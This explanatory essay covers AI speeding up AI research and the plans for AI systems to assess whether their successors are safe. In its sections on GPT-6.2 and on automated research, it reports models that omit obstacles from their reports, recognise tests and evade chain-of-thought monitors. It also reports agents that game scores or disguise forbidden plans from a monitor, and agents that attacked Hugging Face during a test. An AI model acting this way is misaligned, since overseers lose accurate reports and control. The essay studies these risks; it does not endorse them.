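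Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. A researcher who writes an experiment's code in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run.

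Anthropic itself had recently reported a smaller effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it did so with less conviction than before, because models scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress.

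The August statement and METR's figure measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared recent progress to earlier progress, whatever the cause. METR also had results from newer models. But after reading both the public report and a private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

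McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its status under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Based on her reading of the policy and the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### A conclusion without its evidence

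METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

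METR's assessment is itself an output that others may act on, and outsiders have little means of checking it. By contrast, nobody can read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone with a computer and a suitable proof checker can confirm the result. Anyone can read METR's conclusions in a few minutes, but only METR and Anthropic can check whether the evidence supports them. Readers can't learn much from Anthropic's removal of evidence either, because a company would do this whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding something embarrassing.

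METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it could not do this kind of work without the cooperation of AI companies, which give it access and free use of their models. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was too small and poorly framed. This is good evidence of METR's independence, though its assessments could still be wrong. METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

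Public data provide only a partial check on the acceleration. As Zvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR reached a higher figure by including newer models that outsiders can't test. If Anthropic releases those models, other groups can test whether they fit the trend, but this would not show how much of the progress was due to AI.

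A second team with the same access could check the rest, much as a second compiler can expose a fault in the first. Zvi wants the US Congress to demand the full report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust had not requested one for the August report when Zvi wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

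### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers the tests and safeguards for two new models, on 17 November 2026. In passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level. None of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached it in July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Because the claim covers only externally released models, it is unclear whether a model OpenAI kept for its own use reached that level earlier.

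The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model rated High is therefore a strong assistant, which is roughly how METR describes the role of AI at Anthropic.

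Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare two training methods on five datasets. The model can't load one of them, so it runs the comparison on four and reports that the first method won every time. Each number in the report may be correct, but the researcher doesn't know that a fifth of the evidence is missing. She could find out by reading the logs, but the report was meant to save her that work.

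An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no sentence to check. It also matters more when review is the bottleneck, since busy reviewers depend on the models' own summaries to decide what to examine closely. The passages Zvi quotes do not show how often the models left something out or that they meant to deceive anyone, but a researcher who relies on the report is misled whether or not they did.

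OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests. In some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and reported in METR's *Notes* on 16 November that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the setting looks fake.

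OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards for the new models, including those for its own internal use. Outsiders tested an earlier safeguard of this kind in October. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

### How strong the loop is

Some past evidence that AI speeds up research has proved unreliable. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial used models from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so its result is little evidence of how much current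 models help, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the data were too compromised for a reliable answer. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many programmers refused to work without AI, so METR could not get a proper comparison group. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools valuable, but it also rules out the best way to measure that value.

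METR's *Featured Research* reports that in a survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. It adds that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed because people may use AI to quickly do many extra tasks that are hardly worth doing.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone made its researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, but a model may write fifty lines where a person would have written ten. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

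Anthropic published these figures in the year it planned to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate how fast it was moving. However, METR found that the August report understated the acceleration, which is evidence against exaggeration in that report.

The 1.9 figure might also be too high for technical reasons. METR says its index favours tasks with easily checked answers, on which models may improve faster than on the rest of their work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. But the figure could be too low if AI is about to take over more of the research.

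Even if the figure of 1.9 were accurate, it would not show whether AI development will keep accelerating. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new generation also takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next three take about 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months. Good's intelligence explosion requires something like this continued acceleration. If each new generation takes 1.7 times as much work, the next three take about 13.6, 15.4 and 17.5 months. Development slows in this case, even though AI speeds up research by the same factor, because the amount of work grows faster.

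METR saw no strong sign of such diminishing returns, and no major bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data or computing power. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion. Zvi is less hesitant and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require AI to go from assisting researchers to replacing them, and a trend in benchmark scores doesn't show when this will happen.

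### What people still decide

At Anthropic, people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Even when Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

Sceptics can argue that choosing research directions matters most, and that a system unable to do this well is only a very fast assistant. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce such judgement. But it replies that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does much of that work. If people only choose directions, each can direct far more research than before, even if Claude never learns to choose well.

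This reply is convincing about speed but less reassuring about the quality of the decisions, because the people making them have less direct knowledge of the work. A researcher who ran an experiment herself knows which parts went badly, but if Claude ran it, she has to learn this from Claude's report, and she may have thirty others to read that day. As the models produce more results, deciding which to trust takes more of her time, so developers have a growing incentive to hand that decision to AI systems as well.

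## AI systems that judge whether their successors are safe

Some researchers want to hand part of that judgement to AI systems, including whether the next system is safe, because they think people may not be able to do the work alone.

### The plan

In 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, four years to solve alignment for AI systems far more capable than people. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would first build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer have since written about similar plans. Bowkis and colleagues, who criticize the idea, draw on all three for a general outline that treats AI development as a series of agents numbered from 0.

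1. People build Agent 0 and confirm that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

2. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1 and on tests of whether these have worked.

3. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.

4. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, and one of its jobs is to help assess Agent 2.

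At first, the agents write code and run experiments, while people choose the research directions and put the assessment together. Later, the agents take on more of those two tasks, and people act more like a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders.

This approach is attractive because people only have to align a system slightly more capable than the ones they have, which can then help with the next step, rather than work out today how to align a vastly superior machine. Alignment researchers are also scarce, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent. Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, and then use it to make progress on conceptual problems, where answers are harder to check. Refusing help from AI would also be dangerous if the work is too much for people to finish in time.

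The plan resembles the line of dam controllers that each approve the next, but it requires a probability instead of a proof, so Löb's theorem does not block it. Agent 1 must have good intentions, and because it will help assess Agent 2, people must also expect to be able to check its research well enough to rely on it.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which reports an experiment on one part of this plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. In the main dataset, each example is a pair of chatbot replies, and the label marks the better one. The agents had to find a way to train the strong model to be much more accurate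 than the weak one.

Their score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared their findings. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 68%, trained the student first on the examples its teacher was most confident about and then on all of them.

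The agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data, adjusting only their numerical settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

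A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the method tested as the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the original data, so the trial doesn't show how the method that recovered 97% would perform at that scale. They also suspect that they applied the tested method poorly.

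Some agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. Others extracted the correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they caught them and disqualified the entries.

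The score depends on correct labels, which the researchers had but the agents did not. When a successor is more capable than anyone who could label its work, nobody will have correct labels. The experiment is good evidence that agents can improve a training method when someone else can reliably measure success.

### Correcting ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a second group at Anthropic used the same approach on ten faults in how models behave, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to search the literature, propose training methods and try them on a small open model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

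The agents' score combined results from three to five public benchmarks. The result on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score that had been closed, so raising the rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% would count as one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not do well by improving on only one benchmark.

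Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

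Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people proposed one. But the researchers could not see their results and revise, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that starting the agents from a human idea did not improve the results, which is better evidence that the agents did not need human ideas.

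The last experiment comes closest to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This result is promising but easy to overrate. In the main experiments Petri was a separate test, but here Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The two models are also very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. And when one model writes another's training data, it may pass on traits that no one is testing for, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed.

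Another copy of Opus 4.8 monitored the attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601. In most of these, an agent ran the same method again hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would miss it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

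The agents reduced faults that people had already identified and knew how to measure. They did not estimate the probability that a model was scheming, which the plan requires. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be applied to faults that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Two papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

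The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and started from ideas the experts thought reasonable. But they dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few detectors, found they failed, and argued that no such detector could exist, an inference that Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called "a huge leap".

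Each agent could also send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the experts, but it listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and typically added caveats instead of redesigning the research. The reviewer was more lenient than the experts. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

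Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw similar failures, though this agent found a suitable real-world dataset. Stronger models have come out since, so the grades are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

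Still, the contrast with the Anthropic experiments is relevant because a safety assessment requires agents to decide for themselves what counts as good evidence. Agents did this badly, but they did very well when a score showed whether an idea had worked.

### Errors that escape the reviewers

A scheming AI system might sabotage research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside and argue that the plan could fail even if every agent did its best. They fear that the agents will produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong. They are not worried about agents failing to find an alignment method, because then everyone would know that the problem was unsolved.

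Assessing whether a successor is safe depends on fuzzy judgements, some of which people get systematically wrong. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss.

Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, leaving 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The reviewers now catch only 9 errors and miss 17. They find 88% fewer errors than before but miss only about a third fewer, so the training has helped much less than it seems to them. If the agents also produce ten times as much research, the reviewers will miss 170 errors.

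Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test might see. A reviewer who knew about this risk could easily fix it, but reviewers may not check for it because human researchers would be unlikely to make the mistake.

The problem could grow as agents take over more of the work. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people defined the score and the agents only tried to raise it. If agents also invent the measures, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that tries to score higher on it. Eventually the arguments for a system's safety may rely on concepts that people cannot understand at all.

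Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement. They cite evidence that current models make such errors, including a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But people found that cheating, so the figure does not measure how many errors people miss.

### When ten studies count as one

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is right, because someone still has to combine them.

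Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a developer puts the chance that a new agent is scheming at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Agents then carry out ten studies, and each one halves the odds. If the studies are independent, together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds are then 3 to 7,168, which is a chance of about 0.04%.

But if all ten studies rest on the same assumption, so that one good result guarantees the other nine, together they provide only as much evidence as one. The odds of scheming then fall to 3 to 14, a probability of about 18%. A developer who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 400, even if nobody made a mistake in any of them.

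Real cases would usually lie in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the studies are independent and the risk is 0.04%. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence and the risk is still 30%. The overall risk is then about 3%, provided that the results do not change how likely the assumption is. Another hundred studies of the same kind could not bring it below 3%. The developer would do better to test the assumption or look for evidence that does not depend on it.

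Researchers can sometimes see that studies are related, for instance because they use the same technique. Other connections are harder to notice, such as a theory of how language models behave that all the authors take for granted, or a bias that the agents all learned from their training. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study based on the assumption that it could not would fail at the same time.

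The Anthropic experiments show that many agents can produce very similar work. Of the methods Chen and colleagues collected for sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique. Most of Wen and colleagues' agents soon settled on a few ideas when they were not assigned different starting points. The similarity did little harm to Chen and colleagues' results, because a benchmark checked each method separately. But if agents choose evidence for a safety assessment in similar ways, a thousand of their studies may provide no more evidence than a far smaller number of independent ones.

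A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead carry out a few new studies designed to capture what all the original research had found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. People could then check the new studies closely. But if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies might repeat it.

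### Ten generations of small risks

The plan needs good assessments for every generation. If there is a 5% chance at each generation that a misaligned successor passes, the chance of at least one false pass over ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

This calculation assumes the generations are independent. If they share weaknesses, false passes will tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 40%. But a flaw that let one misaligned agent through would probably let the next one through too. A misaligned agent would also help assess its own successor, which would make the mistake harder to discover.

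A false pass might not end in disaster, because people might notice the problem before the agent did serious harm. The calculation shows only how often they would need to catch a problem after a false pass.

Small steps are supposed to make each assessment easier, but they also increase the number of assessments. If a developer takes twenty steps instead of ten and the risk of each step falls from 5% to 2.5%, the total risk is still about 40%. If the risk of each step falls to 1%, the total is about 18%. Smaller steps help only if halving their size more than halves the risk of each. Nobody knows whether it does, and if the main danger is an assumption that every assessment shares, smaller steps may make little difference.

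### Better training and debate

One reply is that agents could learn good judgement from tasks that people can check. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it could then design a new test that revealed whether a model was honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody could confirm that this had worked without being able to judge the new test. If the existing tests measured honesty badly, the agent might learn only to predict their results.

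Anthropic hopes research like the weak-to-strong experiment will help here. A method that lets a strong model learn from a weak teacher's flawed labels might also let an agent learn from people's flawed judgements. The experiment gives this idea some support, but one of the two methods that worked on chat and mathematics worsened results on coding. The researchers could tell because they had the correct answers.

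Developers can more closely approximate the problem of supervising work they cannot verify by choosing tasks that are hard for the supervisor but easy for an expert. A non-expert trains or checks the agent, and the expert then judges how well the agent did. Finished research projects that a model has never seen could serve the same purpose. These tests would show whether a training method improves judgement in general, though not whether it still works when no expert knows the answer.

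Another reply is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. If the claim rests on a chain of logical steps, one false step defeats it, so the opponent only has to point to that step and the judge can ignore the rest.

A safety assessment is harder to divide up. Some of its parts are still fuzzy, such as how relevant one experiment is to scheming. The judge also has to combine the parts. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could evaluate every study correctly and still not know whether the risk was 0.04% or 18%, because the answer depends on how the studies are related.

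Debate could still help if the systems argued about those relations. An opponent could point out that all ten studies share an assumption, and the judge might easily confirm it. This works only if at least one debater notices the assumption. Two copies of the same model may both overlook it, which is a reason to use debaters from different developers. Safety engineers also use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but they can only include connections they already know about.

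Splitting a judgement into parts is worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

### Human research errs too

Defenders of the plan can reply that human researchers also make systematic errors and share assumptions. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' test questions came from a conference whose organisers measured the reliability of expert review in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees assess the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process.

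Bowkis and colleagues accept that people err, but they think AI errors will be harder to find. Even if they are right, a developer that is going to build the successor anyway may do better to have people and agents assess it together than to rely on people alone. Both assessments would be flawed, but agents can run far more tests and may notice faults that a small human team would miss.

If neither human research nor research by AI agents is reliable enough, choosing the better one does not make the successor safe. The fallibility of human research is a good reason to use agents to look for problems, but a weak reason to trust them when they report none. People can often check a demonstrated fault easily, but a claim that nothing is wrong is harder to check.

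People could measure part of this weakness. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one agent hides errors in research papers and a team of people with AI assistance tries to find them. Developers could then use the share of errors the team missed in place of the invented 5%. This estimate might still be too optimistic, because an agent can only plant the kinds of error it knows how to make.

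## Whether the builder should go ahead

A developer that knows how many errors its reviewers tend to miss must still decide whether to build the successor. People disagree about this partly because they put different numbers into the same calculation, and partly because some reject the calculation.

### A small model

Suppose that a good machine brings a benefit *V*, that a bad one causes a loss *L*, and that the machine is bad with probability *p*. If not building is worth 0, building at once is worth on average

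(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*.

Building at once has a positive expected value, and so is better than not building, when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. At *p* = 5%, building at once is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

The builder could also check the machine first. Suppose the check catches a share *c* of bad machines, which the builder then discards, and costs *d* in delay. This is worth

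(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *c*)*L* − *d*,

which is better than building at once when *pcL* exceeds *d*. If the check catches 60% of bad machines, *pcL* is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, so the builder should accept a delay that costs up to 3.

A check can also make a machine worth building when it would otherwise be too risky. At *p* = 15%, building at once is worth −6.5, while checking first is worth 2.5 before subtracting the loss from delay. But real checks sometimes reject good machines. If this one rejected a fifth of them, the builder with *p* = 5% would lose 1.9 in expected benefits, and checking would be worthwhile only if the delay lost less than 1.1.

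The answer also depends on who suffers the loss. A company that gets the whole benefit of 10 but would bear only 10 of the 100 in losses has a threshold of 50% instead of 9%. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), would accept some damage from AI training if the developer could easily pay for it and did. He thinks the case is very different if the damage has no limit.

### Where the model breaks

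A manufacturer can estimate *p* for a new batch of brakes from the failures in earlier batches, but the builder of a machine with an unknown purpose has no such record. If one expert puts *p* at 1% and another at 30%, building at once is worth 8.9 by the first estimate and −23 by the second, and there may be no experiment that can settle which is right. The builder may not know *c* either, because planted errors give only a rough estimate of it.

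If *L* is human extinction, some people would set it at a million times *V*. The threshold would then be about one in a million, and nobody can show that an advanced AI system is that safe. At that threshold, the model supports the same conclusion as the argument for destroying a complex alien message.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends heavily on how developers go about it, though people used to talk about it as a roll of the dice. The model can allow for this by letting *p* change. If six months of safety research cut *p* from 5% to 2.5%, building would be worth 2.75 more, even if the final check caught nothing. But the builder needs some way to tell whether the research has worked. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei never explains why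 he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't.

Rivals complicate the decision further. Suppose two equally able developers each choose whether to check or to rush. A developer that rushes finishes before one that checks, and otherwise each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner gets all the benefit, but a bad machine harms both. With the same numbers as before, and ignoring other costs of delay, one developer's average results are:

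| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 2.75 | −5 |
| Developer rushes | 4.5 | −0.25 |

The developer is better off rushing whatever the rival does. But if both rush, each gets −0.25, while each would get 2.75 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how two developers can sincerely want to slow down and still not do it.

### Do not build

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody should build a machine smarter than people with anything like current methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but this doesn't determine what aims the system will pursue once it has new options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with almost no energy.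 Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to develop similarly strange aims and to use the world's resources for them in ways that people would not survive.

They also argue that developers would have only one attempt. A method for controlling AI can be tested only on systems too weak to take over, where a failure is survivable. It then has to work the first time on a system that could take over, because a failure there would not be survivable.

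This second argument is stronger because, when the possible loss is extinction, the case for not building doesn't require near certainty that the machine will kill everyone. Critics often object to that certainty, and not knowing what a machine will want is a weak reason for it. But someone who puts *p* at 10% has disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares only about the number and hasn't given a reason to go ahead.

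Their remedy is an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who holds more than a handful of the most advanced chips. In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approval could let companies carry on as before with official endorsement.

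A ban gives up all the benefits, including cures for people who are ill now. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A ban also has to cover everyone, because a country that stops alone still faces the danger from machines built elsewhere.

### Slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that developers slow the improvement of their models without halting it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

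Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the AI systems of that time could not deceive people or act in the world well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current systems, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In the model, the value of delay depends on what people can learn in the meantime, so by his account it has risen.

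He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, governments would try to include authoritarian states. The first step makes the others more credible, because an agreement to check is of little use if neither side can see whether the other is rushing.

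In November he also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, with an exemption for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

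A waiting period mainly guards against a future in which generations are developed very quickly. With a 14-day wait there could be at most 26 generations a year, and with a 90-day wait at most four. But if a generation takes four months to develop, a 14-day wait adds only about 12% to that time. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI makes a similar criticism of the legal proposal, saying that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from its current pace.

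OpenAI has suggested limits on ability instead of time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to pass a certain level until their methods for monitoring AI have reached a set milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would measure the level partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly and compare models on the same text. But perplexity does not measure what a model is working toward, so the safety of the scheme would depend on the monitoring milestone, which is much harder to define.

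A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass people. They warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions might be hard to control if it went far beyond human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in June that it would like the world to have the option of a pause, and would expect to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. A shared pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It would also be hard to police, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

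Amodei's position on China makes agreement harder. According to The Indian Express (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026), he wants China to join a slowdown eventually, but he also wants to restrict its supply of advanced chips so that it cannot overtake the United States in the meantime. The restrictions may protect the American lead, but they also give China a reason to see the proposal as a way to hold it back, which is how the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it.

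### Build only with a safety case

A developer can slow down without waiting for an agreement by requiring evidence before each step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In nuclear power, for instance, the operator has to argue that a plant is safe, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

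OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper calls full safety cases something to aim for, because AI systems develop unexpected properties at each new level of ability and are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

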